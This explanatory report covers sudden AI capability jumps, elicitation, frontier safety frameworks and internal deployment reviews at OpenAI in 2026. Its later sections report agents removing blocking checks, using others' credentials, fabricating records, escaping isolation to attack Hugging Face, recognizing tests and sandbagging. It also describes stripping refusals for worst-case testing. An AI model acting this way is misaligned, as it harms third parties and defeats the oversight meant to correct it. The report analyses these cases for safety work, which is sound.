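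Induction heads formed within a short period early in training. In that period, the models also became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer networks, which cannot form induction heads, did not show the change. Olsson's group had strong causal evidence in small models and mostly correlations in large ones. If the link also holds in large models, part of the ability to learn from a prompt arrives abruptly.

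The 2026 study of attention patterns extends this to other abilities. Intervening on a small set of attention heads brought out some abilities before they arose naturally. So the model already had everything else it needed for those abilities, and one missing part delayed them.

Reinforcement learning can produce jumps when only a completed task earns a reward, because the all-or-nothing score is then also the training signal. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a 30-step problem in each round. If it has a 0.80 chance of getting each step right, the 30-step formula gives about a 1% chance that any of the eight succeeds, so the model learns nothing from nearly every round. That chance is 29% at 0.90 per step and 86% at 0.95. Early successes make later ones more likely, so training can appear to have no effect for a long time and then produce rapid improvement.

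Sun and colleagues reported this pattern in 2025 on DELTA, a set of synthetic programming problems. Rewards stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy jumped to almost perfect. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a different change in models trained this way, from carrying out procedures to planning a strategy. Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce sudden jumps, though. In the trillion-weight Ring-Zero model, one-attempt accuracy kept climbing through both phases of training.

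### Predicting when an ability will appear

In 2024, Snell and colleagues proposed a way to predict a jump in ability by fine-tuning models that are still too weak to show it. They fine-tuned several small models that could only guess at a task, using different amounts of data for that task. Fine-tuning made the jump appear in weaker models, and more data moved it further in that direction. They fitted a curve relating the amount of data to the position of the jump, then extended it to the amount of data in a prompt with only a few examples. This gave the size at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

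They tested the method on four standard benchmarks where larger models had already shown a sudden improvement, so they could check its predictions. In some cases it correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024. At that pace, the longest warning would have been a little under a year.

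That would be long enough to prepare safeguards, but the method needs a good set of training examples for the ability. Somebody has to suspect the ability first, and if it is dangerous, they must also collect material that teaches it. The tests also covered growth during pre-training, and a jump from reinforcement learning or a better harness might not follow the same curve.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicts when an ability will appear within a training run. Induction heads suit this kind of forecasting because researchers know what precedes them. The forecasts passed three blind tests, but the paper does not claim they would work for the largest models. Most abilities that worry developers have no known precursor, and a change in the training recipe can change the timing.

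A third difficulty is that developers normally train their largest model only once, so they can't measure how often the alarm would sound when no new ability was about to appear. The paper suggests building a library of training runs in which researchers block an ability, for example by removing the part of the data it depends on. Any alarm for that ability in these runs would be false. This could be done today on small models, and it would make forecasts much easier to trust.

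### A steady index and a surprising test

Ganguli and colleagues argued in 2022 that a developer can estimate a larger model's overall performance, measured by its loss, before paying to train it, but cannot predict which new tasks the model will be able to do. They saw a risk in this because predictable performance gives companies the confidence to invest in a model whose specific abilities the companies discover only after building it.

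Overall performance can improve smoothly even when individual abilities appear suddenly. One possible explanation is that a model learns many separate skills, each of them abruptly. If 1,000 skills count equally and the model learns them at different times, each one raises the average score by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to show up as a jump.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In an edition with data to December 2025, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024. In a later edition, it rose by about 14 points a year after September 2024. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 in September 2026 was roughly on trend.

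AISI's cyber results were much less orderly. AISI estimates how long human experts need for each of its cyber tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not say whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

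It also could not measure exactly how far above the trend they were. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the results can show that it is ahead of the trend but not by how much.

The jump sometimes came without a new model name. A later saved copy of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. An approval for "Mythos Preview" that doesn't specify which copy could cover an ability that nobody had tested when the approval was signed.

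AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder simulation of the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. Its designers left no deliberate way in. The model had to recover a stored form of the administrator's password for the research part of the network, without hints. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would manage it.

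Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and that it succeeded in all 12 attempts. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier in the summer, never succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a rapid advance since April. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year and progress still exceeded them.

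From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy shows a change from nothing to everything. A different set of tests gives a less extreme picture of the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
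| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

These are large gains, but the older model was clearly not at zero. The perfect record on Zero Energy probably reflects both a real, unusually large improvement and all-or-nothing scoring. If Zero Energy were a chain of 30 equally difficult steps, raising the success rate per step from about 0.90 to 0.998 could produce similar results. At 0.998, each run would succeed about 94% of the time, and the chance of a perfect record over 11 or 12 runs would be about 50%.

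The gains also varied within one subject, with the success rate rising by 49 points on the easy challenges and 15 on the medium ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had done slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, which suggests that human difficulty labels poorly predict what a model will be able to do next. The two zeros at the elite level aren't reassuring either, because a score of zero doesn't measure how close the model came to succeeding.

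Zero Energy has serious limits as evidence about real attacks. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that an important Windows protection was off and that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

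### Whether surprise is a reason to delay

A bad forecast is a reason to reassess the forecaster's judgment as well as the model. If AISI's specialists misjudged when a model would pass a test they had just spent five months making difficult, their expectations about abilities they had not tested deserve less trust. So do those of a developer who expected 15 tasks and saw 68. The case for delay is that the approval relied on an understanding of the model that proved wrong, and the developer needs time to find out what else it got wrong. The developer can usually reverse a decision to wait a few weeks, but it cannot take back an open-weight model after release.

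However, surprises are very common. Suppose a developer runs 200 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of an unexpectedly high score. The chance of at least one surprise is then 87%, so a rule that delays every surprising model would delay most models. Many surprising abilities are also harmless, such as unscrambling the letters of a word, which is one of Wei's examples. Penalizing surprises would also give forecasters a reason to make their forecasts vague or too high to exceed.

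Delaying a release also has to accomplish something. Holding back GPT-6.2 Astra because of Zero Energy alone would have kept little from attackers, as GPT-6 Astra could also do it and had been in use since September. The older model took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer one, but $429 is not much of an obstacle. Restricting both models would have given defenders time, though probably not years, because Haigh expects open-weight models to have this ability during 2027.

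Ganguli's argument supports better measurement more directly than it supports delay, though it is sometimes used to justify delay. If overall performance is predictable but individual abilities are not, a normal overall score doesn't rule out an unusual change, so a developer has to test the abilities that could do harm. Ganguli's group recommended better evaluation tools and more testing that deliberately tries to make models misbehave, rather than a general delay.

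A surprise therefore justifies a delay when the ability could cause serious harm, the proposed access would give it to people who don't already have it, and the developer has something specific to find out. The first question is whether the step scores also jumped. If they rose smoothly but nobody had plotted them, the developer can plot them now and make a better forecast, and the delay may be short. If they jumped too, the developer has no trend to extend and much less reason to expect the ability to stay where it is after a few more examples or in the next saved copy of the model.

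## Testing how far a fast learner could get before access widens

A developer that holds back a surprising model should use the time to test it and estimate what it could do with the examples, tools and fine-tuning that users, or anyone who stole the weights, could supply. In the invented case, 40 worked examples raised the score from 12 to 68, and users may have better examples, or ten times as many.

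Testing models without examples can also rank them in the wrong order. Suppose one model solves 20 tasks alone and 25 with examples, while another goes from 12 to 68. The first looks more capable when tested alone, but the second will probably do more once users supply their own material.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated the size of such gains. It reviewed published results for tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that organises a model's work), selection among several answers, and training on generated data, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvements. Most gains were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training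 compute. These figures describe models of that time, and the team ran no experiments of its own. But the harness's effect on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score showed that newer models can also gain from such methods.

### Elicitation, step by step

Elicitation, which may explain the jump from 12 to 68, is also part of safety testing. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to approximate the full capability an attacker could get out of the model. The work has roughly seven steps.

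1. Decide whose abilities the test should imitate. Someone using a chat product can paste in examples but cannot change the weights. Some business customers can fine-tune a copy on the developer's servers. A thief, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model, can do whatever they can afford.
2. Remove the refusals. A model that declines to help with a cyberattack scores zero however capable it is. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, which may mean training a separate variant.
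3. Use the strongest settings. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes capability tests at maximum reasoning effort. For safety behaviour, such as the handling of disallowed content, OpenAI uses the lowest settings in the product, because most usage happens there.
4. Provide the best tools and harness available.
5. Add examples until the score stops rising. Stopping at 40 because staff happened to have 40 measures the staff's supply of examples.
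6. Allow many attempts if the user could tell which one succeeded.
7. Fine-tune the model if the people in step 1 could do so.

The developer needs to test the steps together because their gains don't simply add up. In the invented case, the model might solve 77 tasks with 160 examples and 79 with 320, so the gains from more examples are shrinking. Adding a tool for running code to the 320 examples might raise the score to 86, and fine-tuning on 2,000 solutions might raise it to 93. The developer should use 86 when deciding about a chat product that has the tool, and at least 93 when deciding whether to publish the weights.

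OpenAI calls the result at maximum reasoning effort an upper bound, but more reasoning effort is the only source of improvement this rules out. Its Preparedness Framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because techniques keep improving after the test. For a fast learner, it is much safer to treat the result as a lower bound.

A developer that applied worst-case results to every decision would hold back useful products unnecessarily. A score of 93 reached after weeks of specialist work is little guide to what customers could do if they can only type into a chat window. OpenAI therefore matches the elicitation to the expected access, and gives the example of fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. That works for access the developer grants, but not for access gained by theft. A developer needs one estimate of what permitted users could do with the model and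 another of what thieves could do with stolen weights, and the second should determine how heavily it guards the weights.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the release. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a large computing budget.

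The researchers first removed the model's refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Then, to train it in biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web during reinforcement learning. For cybersecurity, the model practised capture-the-flag challenges, which involve finding a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system.

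The fine-tuned gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both subjects. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss increased what was possible in biology with open-weight models only slightly, if at all. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

The design is good because it tests the model that attackers could make instead of the one the developer planned to publish. Its obvious weakness is that OpenAI wanted to release the models, and its own staff decided how hard to try. Its staff were probably better at fine-tuning than most attackers, but attackers can keep trying for years, with methods that did not exist in 2025.

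One fine-tuned score wouldn't be enough to show how far a fast learner could get. If its ability is still climbing steeply when the training data runs out, the score depends mainly on how much data the testers collected. Testers could train copies of the model on 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples and plot the scores. If the curve is flat by 1,000, an attacker with more of the same data would probably gain little. If it is still rising at 3,000, the testers have not found the worst case.

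### How long a test result lasts

Even a thorough test goes out of date as developers train new versions and build better harnesses. If ability doubles every $D$ months, an ability of $A$ today becomes $A \times 2^{t/D}$ after $t$ months. Suppose the capability threshold is $m$ times today's ability. Setting $2^{t/D} = m$ gives the time until the trend reaches the threshold, and the next test is due within that time:

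$$t = D \times \log_2(m)$$

For example, suppose the threshold is the ability to complete tasks that take an expert eight hours, and the model can complete two-hour tasks. The margin is then $m = 4$. If ability doubles every four months, the next test is due within $4 \times \log_2(4) = 8$ months. If 40 examples double the model's ability, so that it can complete four-hour tasks, the margin falls to $m = 2$ and the next test is due within four months. If a set of examples quadrupled its ability, the model would already be at the threshold and no time would remain.

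Measurement error also reduces the time available. If the true ability might be 1.5 times the measured one, the developer should subtract another $4 \times \log_2(1.5)$, or about 2.3 months, which leaves about seven weeks. If safeguards take two months to build, the developer should already have started.

The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Doubling has a clear meaning on the scale. The share of tasks solved won't do, because it cannot exceed 100%, and going from 12 to 68 does not mean that ability grew 5.7 times. Task length works better.
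- Growth is steady. A sudden jump of the kind described in the previous section could use up the whole margin between two tests.
- The doubling time comes from similar tasks and similar changes. A trend across new models includes new training, so it may overstate how fast one finished model improves through better harnesses alone.
- The gain from examples stays the same. If the next model learns faster as well as starting higher, the formula gives too much time.

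The best-known doubling times come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times, depending on the starting year. AISI's May 2026 analysis (see the previous section) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) give later estimates. The table shows how much the choice of doubling time affects the invented case.

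| Reading | Doubling time | Next test due, $m = 4$ | Next test due, $m = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 12.9 months | 6.4 months |
| METR, since 2023 | 131 days | 8.6 months | 4.3 months |
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 5.8 months | 2.9 months |
| AISI, for METR's 80% horizon | 4.2 months | 8.4 months | 4.2 months |
| Anthropic | About 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |

METR has warned about the precision of its figures. In March 2026, its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reported a correction that cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut moves the due date by 1.3 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) adds that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. The formula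 therefore lacks a reliable starting point for the strongest models, and the developer needs harder tasks before it can calculate a date.

A horizon at 50% success may also be the wrong measure for a dangerous ability. An attacker who can try 20 times may need only a 10% success rate, and a model can usually complete longer tasks at 10% than at 50%. In that case, the model is closer to the threshold than the published horizon suggests.

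### What the companies' frameworks require

Leading developers publish frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when they find one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. Seven cover elicitation, and nine cover when or how often to test.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new laws in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

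Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* differ from OpenAI's documents mainly in what triggers a new test. The table uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which gave the most specific rules, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework.

| Company | When to test again | How much elicitation | What margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For new frontier models, major changes in access, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | Strongest settings, few refusals, best available harness, and fine-tuning if the weights will be public | "Appropriate" margins, with no number |
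| Anthropic (version 2.2) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation gains | Allows for jailbreaks and stolen weights, and considers fine-tuning, scaffolding and expert prompting | A forecast of gains before the next full test, with no fixed number |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Regularly, and for models with exceptional gains | Scaffolding and other additions that people are likely to build around the model | Alert thresholds meant to give warning before the next test, with no general number |

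(Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's refusals.)

None of these documents lists fast learning as a reason to retest. OpenAI's "unexpectedly significant increases in capability" comes closest, and a jump from 12 to 68 would probably qualify if the company noticed it. But the phrase applies to updates and to smaller models trained from larger ones, and a developer that tests only without examples would see no increase. Google DeepMind allowed for more frequent tests if the rate of progress made its safety buffer inadequate, but this means progress over time, which can be slow even when each model learns quickly from a prompt.

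In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0, which relies on Risk Reports that the company said it would publish every three to six months. Anthropic did not mention speed of learning as a trigger in its announcement either. If ability doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months. A six-month interval is therefore too long for the model in the invented case, whose margin is only twofold once it has the examples.

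OpenAI's margin is clearer from its decisions than from its written policy. The company has treated a model as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced such a case on 7 August, when the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. This approach accounts for uncertainty about the current model, but it does not specify how close to a threshold that model must be before the company should worry about next month's model.

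Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. This gap is especially serious for a fast learner, since users may teach it a subject that no framework lists. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised.

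A developer could easily write a rule for when fast learning should trigger more testing. The developer could give every new model the same set of examples in each dangerous subject, then retest the model with more help if its gain exceeded its predecessor's by a fixed amount. The rule has to compare the two models because nearly every capable model learns something from examples. The developer would also have to replace the examples regularly, since they might otherwise end up in later models' training data.

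### Three ways of measuring behaviour

Elicitation estimates what a model can do, but an access decision also depends on what the model tends to do, especially whether it follows its instructions outside of tests. In December 2026, OpenAI described three ways it measures this, which it calls alignment measurement.

The first is a fixed set of tests for known failures, such as getting around restrictions, hiding obstacles from users, exceeding permissions and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. Because the tasks stay the same, OpenAI can compare model generations and notice when a model gets worse. But the tests cover only failures that somebody has already thought of. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had produced failures that the company's earlier tests missed. OpenAI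 paused access and built new tests based on those failures.

The second is observation during training and real use. In one case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include security notifications and switched them off. Few testers would have thought to check for that misunderstanding. Observation has weaknesses too, because rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors miss some of them, and OpenAI's researchers use models differently from its customers.

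To make comparisons fairer, OpenAI also has different models continue the same real conversations, with identifying details removed. For tasks that use software tools, a second model uses a snapshot of the code and a record of the original session to imitate the tools' responses.

The third is adversarial auditing. OpenAI gives auditor agents a large computing budget to search for misbehaviour, and the agents change the task and its surroundings after each attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave a restricted environment to recover lost data, and made up replacement records without telling the user.

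Auditing suits a fast learner best because auditors can adapt. For instance, they could supply examples of careless work and see whether the model copies the carelessness along with the skill. A fixed test would reveal this only if it included such examples. However, an auditor's success rate doesn't show how often the failure will happen in ordinary use, so the developer still needs the other two methods.

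### Models that recognise tests

All three methods become less reliable if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls a model's reasoning about how it is graded, rewarded or overseen "metagaming". The version OpenAI published reports that such reasoning increased during some of the reinforcement learning meant to improve the capabilities of o3 and later models.

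*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper on continuing real conversations, reports that GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognizing a test roughly 100 to 1,000 times more often in traditional alignment tests than in real use. The rate in simulated use was much closer to the real one. But OpenAI warns that later models can notice inconsistencies in the imitated tool responses, so they may recognize a simulation that seemed real to earlier models.

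A model may also distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a probe, which is a simple classifier, to the internal activity of six open-weight models. At its best layer in each model, the probe scored a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real one more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is moderate evidence that the models silently recognize tests, though the probe may partly have picked up differences in style that do not affect what the models do.

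OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, which is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave well in tests and worse afterwards. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the figures from the underlying study, which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on 3 November. They compared how six models did on a test called Respecting Warnings and in similar cases from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Every model did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

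The models' reasoning identified the situation as a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Their success seems to have depended more on what they identified as the test's purpose than on whether they recognized it as a test. Models that correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a malicious instruction planted in its material has a reason to ignore it, and models that identified the test as one of resisting such instructions succeeded only 22.8% of the time.

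Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. The guesses were also not randomly assigned, so cases that looked like planted instructions may have been harder for other reasons. Still, models that scored better in the test tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it gave the wrong failure rate for each.

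This result shouldn't reassure a developer much, because a different guess could just as easily make a model look safer than it is. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) collects mixed findings. In one study, making models more or less aware of a test shifted their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. In another, adding or removing statements about being in a test had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

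Making tests more realistic will not always keep a model from recognizing them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that some recognition may be unavoidable when the task itself is the clue. Developers rarely let current models do the high-stakes work in which the worst failures could happen, so being given such work is good evidence that a model is being tested.

A model that recognizes a capability test could also distort the result by deliberately doing worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. The unaided score of 12 would then understate what the model could already do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists two possible responses: use elicitation methods that overcome the sandbagging, or make a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored. Fine-tuning on correct solutions may help with the first, because it rewards the model for showing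 what it can do. But if a few solutions produce a high score, the developer has to work out whether the model learned quickly or, more worryingly, had been holding back.

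## How developers approve a system for internal use

After testing a surprising model, the developer has to decide whether its own staff may use it for real work. Employees work with source code, private messages and the company's servers, and a model that works for them can often access these too. Internal deployment can therefore be a bigger step than it looks, even though the users are employees and the company can withdraw the model at any time.

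OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

### One model's path through OpenAI's process

OpenAI relies on four layers of protection. Alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend. Security and sandboxing limit the files, tools and networks the model can access. Blocking safeguards, such as classifiers that check each request or action, stop dangerous requests and actions. Monitoring systems check for bad behaviour and alert people who can step in. The balance between the layers changes as the model's access grows.

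| Stage | What the model can reach | Layers that matter most | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated machines with no live internet | Sandboxing and monitoring | Safety documentation for the training run, and repeated attempts to break the sandbox |
| Internal deployment | The internet, Slack, source code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easy the model is to monitor |
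| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards | Wider safety tests, outside testing of the most capable models, and alerts from internal use |

In the research stage, OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm, so it depends on isolation to contain the model. Sandboxes restrict the model's privileges, virtual machines separate its work from the host computer, and an outer boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep attacking this system to see whether they can escape or contact agents they are not supposed to reach.

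OpenAI isolates a model most strictly when the fewest people are using it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, gives OpenAI's reasons. At that stage, the model has not finished its safety training or its reviews. Researchers also sometimes run models on a much larger scale than customers do. For example, OpenAI once set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one.

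Internal deployment takes the model out of the sandbox. Staff might use it in their own version of ChatGPT, for example, and what they see helps OpenAI decide about a public release. OpenAI calls internal deployment a major change in risk because the model's actions can now directly affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

Before that move, OpenAI tests the model for known failures and replays records of staff's work with Codex to see how the new model tends to behave. The replays are especially useful for a fast learner because they contain the files, corrections and worked solutions that staff actually provide, which give the model a chance to learn before anyone measures its behaviour. The replays are limited because staff did the recorded work with an older model and will probably give a more capable one harder jobs and more freedom.

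OpenAI also tests monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes "I will cheat here" in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Once staff have access, the classifiers against cyber and biological misuse have the same configuration as in the public product. By default, staff who use Codex must also use Auto-Review, which checks for risky actions and refers them back to the user. Monitoring covers all internal use of frontier models and is particularly meant to detect confidential data leaving the company.

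For external deployment, OpenAI adds more tests and reviews the alerts from internal use for signs that the underlying model's behaviour has changed. Internal use thus provides evidence for deciding on public release, but only if the alerts reach the people making that decision.

### Who decides

Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

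Those roles cover the severe risks in the Preparedness Framework. For the three stages in general, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. At an approval gate, named people must accept stated evidence, but OpenAI's wording doesn't specify who accepts it when the group is not involved. The people who can refuse approval also work for the company, except for any outside directors on the board's committee, whose role is oversight.

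A developer copying this process could fix the problem with little effort by writing down, for each gate, who must sign, which version of the model they are approving, and what result would make them refuse. Without the last item, reviewers who see a jump from 12 to 68 may spend the meeting explaining it instead of deciding whether it affects approval.

### High and Critical capability

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds for them, High and Critical. A model with High capability could strengthen existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create entirely new ways of causing such harm, and OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it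 plans to release the model.

Critical applies so early because keeping a model away from customers doesn't remove all of its risks. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model itself could do damage from inside the company. Self-improvement is the clearest case, since a model that speeds up AI research would have most of its effect in the developer's laboratory.

OpenAI first applied the higher threshold to Astra. On 7 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capability, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the designation. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September,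 27 days after the first warning.

The framework requires sufficient safeguards during development, so a company that already had them could continue, and the company decides for itself whether they are sufficient. This is weaker than the commitment described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which is to pause development once a model reaches Critical. The rule still had an effect, because OpenAI acted on it before it was sure about Astra.

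### The incidents that changed the process

In July 2026, OpenAI reported pausing internal use of a long-running model after failures that its tests had missed. Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that staff had used the model on open-ended problems, including work that OpenAI said disproved a well-known conjecture about distances between points. The model's persistence made it useful but also gave it more chances to take actions that users had not wanted. OpenAI restored limited internal access after improving the model's training and monitoring.

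This is roughly how internal deployment should work when a test turns out to be inadequate. Few people had access, somebody was watching, and the company could withdraw the model. It also means that the company approved the model for internal use based on tests that did not cover its most important new feature, how long it could keep working.

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was far more serious. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation that month, OpenAI's agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The main model, which OpenAI had no plans to release, was a research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

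METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined an attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A test of dangerous ability thus led to a real attack that nobody had asked for, which is a strong argument for approving the test environment as carefully as the product.

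日本時事新聞 reports that an internal service the agents were misusing became unstable on 4 July, and that OpenAI began treating this as a security incident the next day. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says that the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, and that OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI therefore had a sign of trouble about two weeks before it connected its agents to the attack.

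On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach specifically, but the official version of the post names the breach and Astra's possible Critical rating as the two developments behind the work.

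Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that, under its new monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Uncertainty is therefore enough to stop the work, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

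On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The date comes from 日本時事新聞's account of OpenAI's own report, and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* gives the same date. Some news reports say 2 September, but the later date also fits OpenAI's decision to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October.

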